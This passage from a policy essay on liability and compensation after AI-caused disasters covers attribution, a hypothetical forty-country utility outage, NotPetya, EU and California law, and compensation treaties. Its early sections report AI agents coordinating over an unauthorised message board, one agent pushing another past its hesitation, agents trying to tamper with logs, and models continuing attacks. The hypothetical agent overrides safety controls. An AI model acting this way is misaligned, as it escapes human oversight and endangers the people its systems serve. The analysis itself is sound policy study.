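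Identifying the model does not identify the person who used it. Thousands of people may have identical copies of a downloadable model, and its behaviour may not reveal whose copy was used. When a model runs on its developer's servers, account records help, but outsiders usually have to trust the developer's interpretation of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had released no technical data that would let others investigate, and questioned why Chinese attackers would use Claude instead of a Chinese model.

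Working out who instructed a model can be just as difficult. If investigators have the weights, they can compare them with the original release to check whether somebody changed them. But an agent also acts on text it reads while working. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents passed goals to one another through a message board that nobody had authorised. When one agent hesitated because the next step seemed unauthorised, another posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, although no person had given that order.

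Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. Investigators may therefore need a second copy of the records, kept where the agents could not reach it.

Even with all of this evidence, investigators would have to explain why the harm happened. They could try to reproduce it, but an AI model may behave differently each time. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic's staff replayed the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the runs. A court's view of how cautious the model was would therefore depend on whether it saw only the original record or only the replays.

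Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that the true rate is probably lower, because the software running the simulation actively pushed the model towards bad behaviour. In court, each side would hire experts to argue about such a figure.

A defendant could also blame the victim. Anthropic's models got into some systems by exploiting basic weaknesses such as weak passwords, so a developer could argue that a careful company would have kept them out.

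### An outage in forty countries

These problems would be much worse in a larger disaster. A laboratory in California might publish the weights of a capable model. A firm in Singapore might then train the model further to manage industrial equipment and sell its version. A German maintenance company might use that version as an agent to install software updates for electricity and water companies in forty countries.

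One Sunday night the agent installs a faulty update everywhere at once. Equipment begins to fail, and the agent overrides local safety controls to finish the installation. Some cities have no power or water for nine days, and hospital patients die.

The Californian laboratory says the model that failed is no longer its own. It has test results showing that the original almost never overrode a safety control, and its licence prohibited use in critical infrastructure. In its view, the Singaporean firm's training removed the model's caution.

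The firm in Singapore replies that it taught the model only about pumps and transformers, and that the original model already tended to push on with a task when it met an obstacle. It also points out that its manual recommended having a person approve every update.

The German company admits it switched off the approval step because nobody could have checked thousands of updates a night. But it believes an intruder caused the disaster. Its logs contain an unfamiliar instruction from forty minutes before the first failure. The last eleven minutes of the logs are missing because the computer that stored them lost power in the outage.

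It also accuses the utilities of neglecting their manual controls, so that a disruption that could have lasted one night lasted nine days. The utilities answer that they paid the German company so that they would need fewer engineers.

Experts then run each version 1,000 times in a simulated network. The original model overrides a safety control in 4 runs and the Singaporean version in 30. Adding the German company's instructions raises the number to 400. The laboratory points to the increase from 4 to 30, and the Singaporean firm points to the increase from 30 to 400. The German company points out that the original rate was not zero. Another team gets different numbers from a different simulation.

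This is still a fairly favourable case, because investigators have all the versions and most of the logs. If the German company had deleted its copy of the model, they could not run the most important test. If the instruction did come from an intruder, they would have to start again with an unidentified person.

The European Court of Human Rights did not need to identify who shot down flight MH17, because Russia was responsible for the actions of every plausible culprit. In the hypothetical outage, no single state would be responsible for all of the possible culprits, which are a laboratory in California, a firm in Singapore, a company in Germany and an unknown intruder. Each government might prefer an explanation that blamed another country's company.

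### NotPetya

A comparable dispute followed NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other businesses. The American government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and several of their allies agreed. Russia denied it. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers and set out the accusations in much more detail, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

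NotPetya left copies of itself on the computers it infected, so security companies in many countries could examine its code and compare it with earlier attacks. Investigators of an AI catastrophe might not have a copy of the model to examine, because an AI agent can do its damage from a distant server and leave the victim with only a record of what it did.

Others were also to blame. The attackers got in through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya then spread partly by using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost control of. Many companies had not installed Microsoft's March 2017 patch for the weakness this tool exploited, though NotPetya could also spread in other ways. When governments blamed Russia, they did not say how much responsibility these others bore.

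The finding did not get Merck any money from Russia. Merck claimed on its insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia's alleged role made the attack an act of war, which the policies excluded. In May 2023, almost six years after the attack, an appeals court in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

### Logging and reporting duties

A reasonable reply is that governments could require companies to keep better records and report incidents quickly. The Hugging Face case supports this because OpenAI identified its own models within about a day of the alert. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

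The European Union's AI Act already imposes some of these duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. An accompanying code of practice sets a two-day deadline for an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

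The Act also requires "high-risk" systems, including some that help run electricity and water supplies, to keep automatic logs. Companies generally have to store the logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

California's law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026, gives their developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a break-in that only exposed a company's data would probably not qualify on that ground. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties, and argued that the country could not wait for something worse to happen.

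Such laws would be most useful when a model runs on the servers of a developer that obeys them. In the invented outage, a second set of logs in another city might have preserved the missing eleven minutes and shown whether there was an intruder. The laws would help much less when a model has been downloaded to private computers, because its developer cannot see or report what happens there and a criminal can turn off the logging.

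Somebody also has to read the records. Anthropic had the evidence of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone found it. A 15-day deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not help much when discovery takes that long. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know the board existed.

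Claimants would need access to the records too. Companies send incident reports to regulators, but California exempts these reports from its public records law. Trade secrets and customers' privacy justify some confidentiality, but a claims body would need the power to see the reports and question the people who wrote them.

Better logs would settle many disputes about who did what. They would help less in deciding whether to blame the model or the way somebody used it, because Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant even when they had the full record. To decide that, investigators need the exact model and enough time to test it. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Requiring every company in the chain to preserve its version of the model after a serious incident, and to let independent experts examine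 it, would probably help claimants more than a shorter reporting deadline.

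## How responsibility is divided when many developers contributed

Paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 named only Iraq, so the UNCC never needed a rule for dividing liability. A claims body dealing with the hypothetical outage in forty countries would need one. Even if investigators established exactly what the laboratory in California, the firm in Singapore and the company in Germany each did, someone would still have to decide how much each owed and who should bear the loss if one could not pay.

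### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose the outage caused losses of $100 billion and a court holds all three companies liable. It sets the laboratory's share at 40 per cent, the Singaporean firm's at 35 per cent and the German company's at 25 per cent. The Singaporean firm can pay only $5 billion.

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The victims collect $40 billion, $5 billion and $25 billion, or $70 billion in total, and bear the remaining $30 billion themselves.

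Under joint and several liability, a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. The victims receive the full $100 billion, provided that the laboratory and the German company can pay $95 billion between them. If those two companies split the missing $30 billion in proportion to their own shares, the result looks like this:

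| | Share of responsibility | Pays under several liability ($ billion) | Pays under joint and several liability ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in California | 40% | 40 | 58.5 |
| Firm in Singapore | 35% | 5 | 5 |
| Company in Germany | 25% | 25 | 36.5 |
| Victims receive | | 70 | 100 |

The case for joint and several liability is that the other two companies, unlike the victims, helped to cause the disaster. The German company could also have asked whether its supplier had enough insurance, which a hospital patient could not. Under several liability, it would have had little reason to ask, because its supplier's bankruptcy would not have increased what it owed.

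The rule is harder to justify when a rich company has a tiny share of the responsibility. If the laboratory were only 1 per cent responsible but had nearly all the money, it could have to pay nearly all the damages.

Under either rule, victims can collect only what the liable companies have. Joint and several liability lets them collect all of it, up to the whole loss. If the laboratory had $50 billion and the German company $15 billion, victims would receive $70 billion under joint and several liability and $60 billion under several liability.

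Countries differ in which of these rules they use, and many combine them. According to Opinio Juris' *General Principles of International Law for Apportioning Responsibility* (2010), one scholar who surveyed the laws of fifteen countries concluded that wrongdoers who act independently should be severally liable for harm that can be divided, and jointly and severally liable for harm that cannot. California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but several liability to pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50 per cent responsible, so these victims would probably receive $70 billion there.

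A patient's death in the outage is an indivisible harm, but a court could divide some of the other harm by time. The utilities that neglected their manual controls did not cause the first night without power, but they may share responsibility for the eight days that followed.

### When nobody knows the shares

Experts in a real case might not agree on percentages like those the court used in this example. Under several liability, every percentage point of blame that moves to the Singaporean firm costs the victims $1 billion. They recover $95 billion if its share is 10 per cent and $45 billion if it is 60 per cent. The other two companies therefore have a strong reason to blame the one that cannot pay. If the court divided responsibility equally because it had no agreed percentages, the victims would receive about $71.7 billion. If it required them to prove each company's share, they might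 receive nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover $100 billion without establishing each company's percentage, and the companies have to settle the shares among themselves. This is probably the best argument for the rule in AI cases, because the companies know far more than the victims about what each company did to the model.

Better experiments might not settle the shares, because dividing responsibility is partly a judgement about blame, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. In the experts' simulations of the outage, the failure rate was 4 in 1,000 with the laboratory's contribution alone, 30 when they added the Singaporean firm's and 400 when they added the German company's. Dividing responsibility according to those increases would give the laboratory 1 per cent, the Singaporean firm 6.5 per cent and the German company 92.5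 per cent. But without the laboratory there would have been no model to retrain or run, so one could also defend equal shares. A judge might care more that the German company had switched off the approval step than about any of these numbers.

### When a contributor is anonymous

In a variation on this example, an anonymous person takes the place of the Singaporean firm. This person downloads the laboratory's model, retrains it and puts it back online, where the German company finds it. The victims cannot collect anything from this person, so they recover $65 billion under several liability. Under joint and several liability, they still recover $100 billion if the other two can pay.

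But joint and several liability only helps against parties who are liable. The laboratory may persuade the court that it owes nothing for a model that a stranger altered. The German company would then be the only defendant, and few companies could pay $100 billion.

Investigators may also know that one of several companies caused the harm but not know which one. American courts have dealt with this problem in two well-known ways. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. Summers could not prove whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show he had not caused the injury.

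The other approach is market-share liability, which the same court introduced in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made the pills. In 1989 New York's highest court went further and held companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy liable even if they could prove they had not made the pills in question.

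This approach would work badly for most AI catastrophes. DES pills all had the same formula and carried the same risk, whereas AI models behave differently from one another, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Copies of a downloadable model are identical, but they all come from one developer, so investigators need to identify the user rather than the developer.

Market-share liability also works best over many cases. A company with a tenth of the DES market would pay about a tenth of the damages in each case, and in the long run its total payments would roughly match the harm its pills had done. After a single AI catastrophe, most of the companies would pay for harm they did not cause.

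### Rules for states

The governments that failed to supervise these companies might owe compensation too. Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may hold any of them responsible, but it may not recover more than it has lost. If one state pays, the article preserves any right it has to seek a contribution from the others.

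Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together, sued only Australia over land ruined by phosphate mining. In 1992 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) let the case proceed without deciding whether Australia would owe all the compensation or only part. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars, and the other two states contributed 12 million each.

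Article 47 is less helpful if the United States, Singapore and Germany each failed to regulate a different company, because those would be three separate wrongful acts. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that each state is then responsible for its own conduct, and warns against assuming that national rules on joint and several liability apply between states. *Invoking, Establishing and Remedying State Responsibility in Mixed Multi-Party Disputes*, a study of a Channel Tunnel arbitration, also starts from the position that international law has no general rule of joint and several responsibility. States can create one by treaty.

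Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and other international lawyers (2020) propose a more generous rule in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*. When several states or international organisations contribute to an indivisible injury by acting wrongfully, together or separately, each would have to make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. One that paid in full could then recover from the others.

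Nollkaemper and colleagues suggest two tests for deciding who contributed. One is whether a state's conduct played more than a minimal role in causing the injury. The other is whether it belonged to a set of contributions that were together enough to cause it. In one example, fifteen states pollute the sea enough to wipe out a species, and five more add pollution that is not needed to do so. Nollkaemper and colleagues would include all twenty, since a state should not escape responsibility just because others had already done enough damage.

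This would help claimants whose losses came from several wrongful acts combined. By contrast, the UNCC's E2 panel compensated losses from both the invasion and the embargo only if either one alone would have been enough to explain them. The comparison is imperfect because the embargo was lawful.

The principles are less useful when investigators do not know which of several states caused an injury. The group cites *Summers v. Tice* as an example of several bullets killing one person, but Summers survived, and the difficulty was finding out who had shot him.

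The principles also do not cover companies and are not binding. The group says it did not separate existing law from proposals for developing it, so a government could reasonably dispute the duty to pay in full. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a reply that concentrates on states responsible for a single wrongful act, criticizes the principles for making matters more complex than they already are. Going to court may not resolve the uncertainty either. Nollkaemper argues in *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* that international adjudication is becoming less suited to shared responsibility even as the law increasingly accommodates it.

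### Congo v. Uganda

The ICJ dealt with shared responsibility in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda over its part in the war of 1998 to 2003. In 2005 the court held Uganda responsible for using force unlawfully, for killings and looting by its troops, and for failing to protect people in Ituri, a district it had occupied. Uganda could not reopen those findings when the court later decided compensation, much as Iraq could not dispute its liability before the UNCC.

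Congo asked for about $11.3 billion in compensation. In the ICJ's *Armed Activities* (2022), the judges awarded $325 million, less than 3 per cent of that:

- $225 million for harm to people
- $40 million for damage to property
- $60 million for the loss of natural resources

Uganda was to pay in five annual instalments, the last due on 1 September 2026. Half of Congo's claim was for damage to its economy as a whole. The judges rejected that part because the link to Uganda's conduct was not direct and certain enough.

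The armies of several states and many rebel groups had fought in the war, so a large number of injuries had more than one cause. The judges held Uganda liable for all the damage in Ituri, even damage done by rebels, unless it could prove that a particular injury had not resulted from its failures as the occupying power. They reversed the usual burden of proof because Uganda had controlled the area.

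Outside Ituri, Congo had to prove the link between Uganda's conduct and the damage. It argued that Uganda should pay for 45 per cent of the damage, roughly the proportion of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The judges found that this figure had no basis "in law or in fact". But they also held that a state does not escape liability merely because its conduct was one of several causes.

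Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other, was the clearest case of shared responsibility. The judges accepted that the fighting could plausibly have injured 1,937 civilians. They explained that one of several wrongdoers must sometimes pay for the whole injury, and that in other cases each should pay for part of it. They did not say which rule applied to these civilians. They said they could not assign Uganda a specific share, and they covered the injuries in the lump sum for harm to people.

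The judgment is encouraging for claimants because the ICJ awarded compensation without setting exact percentages of responsibility, even though Rwanda was not a party. But the lump sum is a poor guide for later cases, because nobody can work out from it how much Uganda paid for Kisangani or how much it could fairly ask Rwanda to repay.

In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ cited this judgment as evidence that the ordinary rules can handle harm from many states. Its quotation joined the beginning of one sentence to the end of the next, which removed the statement that a single wrongdoer may have to pay in full and left only the option of dividing responsibility. This may have been careless editing, but a government resisting joint and several liability would quote the 2025 version.

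The ICJ also advised that courts cannot presume causation and should determine each state's part case by case. It noted that scientists can determine how much each state has contributed to global emissions. There is no comparable unit for measuring what each company contributed to an AI system's behaviour.

### Europe's new rules for AI products

The European Union's new rules on defective products will let claimants hold many companies in the AI supply chain jointly and severally liable. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict (no-fault) liability on manufacturers. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

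The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Developers change their AI systems so often that many older systems will probably be covered before long.

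Under the directive:

- The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for the whole product, including defective components that it built in or allowed others to add.
- The manufacturer of a defective component is liable as well, and claimants can recover the full loss from either of them.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect.
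- The original manufacturer can escape by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from software, updates or modifications within its control.

These rules are easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a retrained AI model. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody intended to change, so it is hard to say which "part" of a model it left unchanged. In the hypothetical outage, the Singaporean firm would argue that the model's tendency to continue past obstacles came from the laboratory, and the laboratory would argue that the defect appeared later. Each would have to prove its own defence, and if both failed, each could be liable for the full loss.

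If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for claimants to prove a defect or its link to the damage, they need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works internally. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states generally may not depart from the directive's rules. But according to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding tests for "excessive difficulties", which courts may have to review.

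The directive exempts free and open-source software that is supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. The laboratory in California would probably claim this exemption for its downloadable model. However, the European Parliament and Council describe open-source software as software that anyone is free to use and change, and the laboratory's licence prohibited use in critical infrastructure. This restriction, which the laboratory cites in its defence, might therefore disqualify the model from the exemption.

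The German company used the model to provide a service, and the directive does not cover services as such. Victims might therefore have to show that the company was negligent under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive's larger limitation is that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Property and data used for work are mostly excluded. The family of a patient who died in the outage could claim, but a company whose factory stood idle for nine days could not. Much of the $100 billion would probably fall outside the directive.

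In California, where the laboratory is based, a law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that someone else in the supply chain was more to blame.

### A declaration naming a class of companies

An advance declaration could make every company that developed, modified or operated the AI system jointly and severally liable for the direct losses, even if nobody could yet say what each one owed. Their shares could be decided later. The Security Council likewise declared Iraq liable in Resolution 687 without saying how much it owed.

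The Council did something similar, in weaker terms, in Resolution 1304, which did not divide the bill for Kisangani between Uganda and Rwanda. The US Congress went much further in the 1980 Superfund law, which made whole classes of parties liable for cleaning up a polluted site, including its owners and the companies that had sent hazardous waste there. Courts have generally imposed joint and several liability when the harm cannot be divided, and the parties can then sue one another over their shares. The clean-up can go ahead during these lawsuits, which can take many years.

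A declaration that made a class of developers liable would still have to define who belonged to it, a question that Resolution 687 did not raise because it held only Iraq liable. The laboratory in California would deny that it had developed "the system" that failed, because the Singaporean firm had retrained it. With joint and several liability, being included could cost the laboratory as much as $95 billion in the original example, so it would fight over membership as hard as it would have fought over its share. An exception for negligible contributions, like the one in the Guiding Principles, would be fairer to minor contributors, but it would also give every company another point to dispute.

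A broader class would also make a Council declaration harder to pass, since each additional company might give another government a reason to object. The Council would still face the legal problem of making a private company liable under international law, and each company would still have a right to a hearing.

A national parliament could avoid some of these difficulties by passing a law before an accident that defines the class of liable companies, at least for those its courts can reach. That would work reasonably well if investigators knew which model had failed and had records of who had changed and operated it. If they suspected several rival models, the class would have to include companies whose systems had played no part in the accident, and those companies would have a good argument for refusing to pay.

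## What could replace a political finding of responsibility

Several treaties specify in advance a single party that must pay for each type of accident, whether or not that party was careless. After a disaster, nobody has to argue over which companies belong to a liable class or win a vote in the Security Council. But victims usually recover less than their full losses, and often no official body determines who was to blame.

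### Satellites

The toughest of these rules applies to states. Under article II of the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), a "launching State" is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim does not have to prove negligence or that the launch broke any rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already made states liable for such damage, and the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the treaty does not explicitly require fault or even a wrongful act.

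A launching state is one that launches the object, pays someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If a private American company launches a satellite from Florida, the United States is liable for the damage it causes, even though the ordinary rules of attribution would not treat the company's conduct as the state's own. A similar treaty on AI could make a country liable for harm abroad caused by any model that a company trained on its territory. Victims would not have to show that the government had regulated the company badly.

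The Convention also makes states jointly and severally liable when they launch an object together, or when their satellites collide and the wreckage hits a third country. The third country can claim its whole loss from either state. The two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault.

A launching state can escape liability only to the extent that it proves the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and it loses even that defence if its own activities violated international law. However, the Convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own citizens.

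Claimants still have to identify the object, prove that it caused their loss and put a value on the damage. Governments first try to settle a claim through diplomacy. If they have not settled it within a year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Unless both sides have agreed to be bound by the commission's decision, they only have to consider it in good faith.

The Convention had its main test in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. According to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the pieces were radioactive, and some were dangerous enough to kill. One had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives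 admitted that the debris came from their satellite.

Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris but claimed only C$6 million. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out costs it would have paid anyway, such as existing staff, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without expressly acknowledging legal liability.

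Even though the cause was admitted and a treaty made fault irrelevant, Canada waited more than three years and recovered half of a modest claim. One possible reason is that the Convention defines damage as injury to people or loss of or damage to property, whereas Canada's costs were mostly for clean-up. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged land by making it unfit for use. After an AI catastrophe, governments could have a similar argument over whether lost data or a week without banking counts as damage.

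Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for very dangerous activities. If that were right, a state might owe compensation for an AI accident without any new treaty. But the settlement did not endorse the argument, and one government's claim is weak evidence of what the law is.

### Nuclear power stations

Channelling means setting a rule, before any accident happens, that places all liability for that type of accident on one named party. For nuclear accidents, that party is the company operating the reactor. The timeline in the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, an industry body, begins with an American law of 1957, followed by the Paris Convention in 1960 and the Vienna Convention in 1963. Governments have since revised both conventions. The latest changes to the Paris Convention date from 2004 but took effect only in 2022.

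The operator is liable without proof of negligence. According to the archival note *Vienna, Paris and Brussels Conventions*, the main exceptions in the original conventions were for warlike activities and some grave natural disasters. Victims generally cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve, even if it was most to blame.

In the hypothetical outage in forty countries, channelling liability to the operator would make the German company owe victims everything, and the laboratory in California and the firm in Singapore would owe them nothing. Channelling it to the original developer would make that developer owe everything instead. In either case, victims would know whom to claim from, but they could collect only what that company and its insurer could pay.

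The nuclear conventions therefore require operators to have insurance or other financial security, and most countries also limit what an operator owes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists these amounts for power reactors:

| Country | Limit of the operator's liability | Insurance or other security |
|---|---|---|
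| Argentina | $80 million | $80 million |
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| Netherlands | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion |

Some states add public money. Members of a European supplementary convention jointly provide €300 million per accident, and a separate global convention provides about $157 million. Finland does not limit an operator's liability for damage in Finland but caps it at €1.2 billion for damage abroad.

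The limits are low for a catastrophe. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Japanese operator's liability was unlimited, but its insurance covered only a tiny part of the damages, and the Japanese government had to step in.

Channelling also fails when the country with the reactor has not joined. The Soviet Union was not a party to either convention when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries for the fallout.

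### Oil tankers

The oil-spill treaties come closer to solving the problem of an unknown culprit. Under the first treaty, described in the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the tanker's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the ship's manager, whether under that treaty or outside it. The owner can later try to recover what it paid from others.

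The shipowner avoids liability only by proving that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or was caused entirely by sabotage or badly maintained navigation lights. Owners carrying larger cargoes must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

An international fund pays if the owner has a defence, cannot pay, or owes less than the damage. A third layer is available in countries that have joined a supplementary fund. These are the current limits, including the lower layers, with the dollar values of March 2025:

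| Who pays | Maximum per spill |
|---|---|
| Shipowner or its insurer (largest ships) | $119 million |
| The 1992 Fund | $270 million |
| The Supplementary Fund | $997 million |

An owner who caused the pollution deliberately, or recklessly while knowing that damage would probably result, loses the right to limit its liability.

Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state pay for the 1992 Fund. To raise £30 million for a spill in Singapore, the Fund charged them about two pence per tonne.

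The 1992 Fund can pay even if nobody knows which ship spilled the oil. In February 2021, tar washed up along Israel's coast. Lloyd's List reports in *Oil fund agrees compensation to Israel for ‘mystery’ tanker spill* that Israel's delegation told the Fund it had no positive proof of who was responsible, although evidence pointed to a tanker carrying oil to Syria. In March 2022 the Fund's members accepted that this was a "mystery spill". According to Lloyd's List, that obliged the Fund to cover Israel's clean-up costs and economic losses, up to $295 million.

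Claimants do have to prove that the oil came from a tanker. A comparable AI fund could require proof that an AI system caused the harm, but not proof of whose system it was. That rule would have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI had never found its own agents' activity in its records. In the hypothetical outage, the fund could pay victims while the three companies and their experts continued to argue.

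The 1992 Fund also deals with large numbers of small claims. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports nearly 35,000 claims from the spill from the tanker Terranova in the Philippines, and 34,063 settled claims from the Princess Empress spill there.

The main threat to the system comes from ships outside it. According to the IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026), the number of uninsured tankers carrying oil under sanctions has grown, and the Fund's director has repeatedly expressed serious concern about a spill from one of them. If such a ship caused a spill in a member state, the Fund would have to pay from the first dollar. A model running on a criminal's private computers would create the same problem for an AI fund.

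### The regulator's decision after Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear law of 1957, gives a regulator a role much like the one the Security Council played over Iraq. Congress added this role in *Public Law 89-645* (1966), which lets the regulator declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator must find both a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation outside the site and substantial actual or probable damage there. No court can review its decision.

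Such a finding settles only the question of wrongfulness, for all claimants at once. Defendants can no longer argue that they were not at fault, that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the injury, or that they have governmental immunity. They also lose some defences based on time limits. But they can still argue that a claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, and every claimant must prove the injury, its cause and its value.

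On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and thousands of people left the area. In July, the regulator began considering whether to make the finding. It set up a staff panel, which received 58 public comments and held a hearing in Harrisburg where seven people spoke.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980), issued on 16 April, was negative. The regulator agreed that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense, but the radiation outside the site was too low. Its test for a person's exposure started at tens of rem, a unit of radiation dose. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem.

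Lawyers for local residents argued that the test would be met for a child who kept moving to stay in the worst place downwind of the plant throughout the 43 days of iodine releases. The regulator called this scenario unrealistic, which seems fair.

The damage test was harder to apply. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and the regulator could not estimate these losses before the courts had dealt with them. It made no finding on damage because the accident had already failed the radiation test. It admitted that its rules seemed to suit a sudden release of radiation rather than a long accident that caused anxiety and evacuations but little contamination, and it promised to reconsider them.

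A legislature that wrote a similar trigger for AI could make the same mistake. If the law required a certain number of deaths, it might exclude an AI system that wiped out millions of people's pension records. The decision also took over a year, compared with eight months for the Security Council's declaration about Iraq, even though the numerical test was meant to speed up compensation.

Public Citizen, a campaign group, had petitioned for the finding in July 1979. Its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* reports that the group received the formal refusal more than two decades afterwards. A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, concludes that Congress should drop the threshold.

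Residents received money without the finding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers spent about $71 million in total on claims and litigation, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Under the 1966 law, emergency payments do not count as an admission of liability, so insurers can help people at once without weakening their position in court. An AI law could easily copy that rule.

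The Act also provides far more money than the nuclear conventions do. Each site has $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would decide how to handle losses above the limit.

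Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The industry replies that nobody would build reactors without it.

### Funds that do not ask who was at fault

A government can also pay victims without holding anyone liable. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001. The law barred the fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, from considering negligence. Claimants had to show that they had been injured or had lost a relative in the attacks, and Feinberg then calculated the loss. By 2004 the fund had paid about $7 billion of public money to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people.

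Families who applied gave up their right to sue the airlines and most other potential defendants. About 97 per cent of the eligible families of the dead accepted this condition. Nearly a hundred families sued instead, some because they wanted to know how the hijackers had passed through airport security. The last of them settled in 2011, and no court held a full trial on whether the airlines were negligent.

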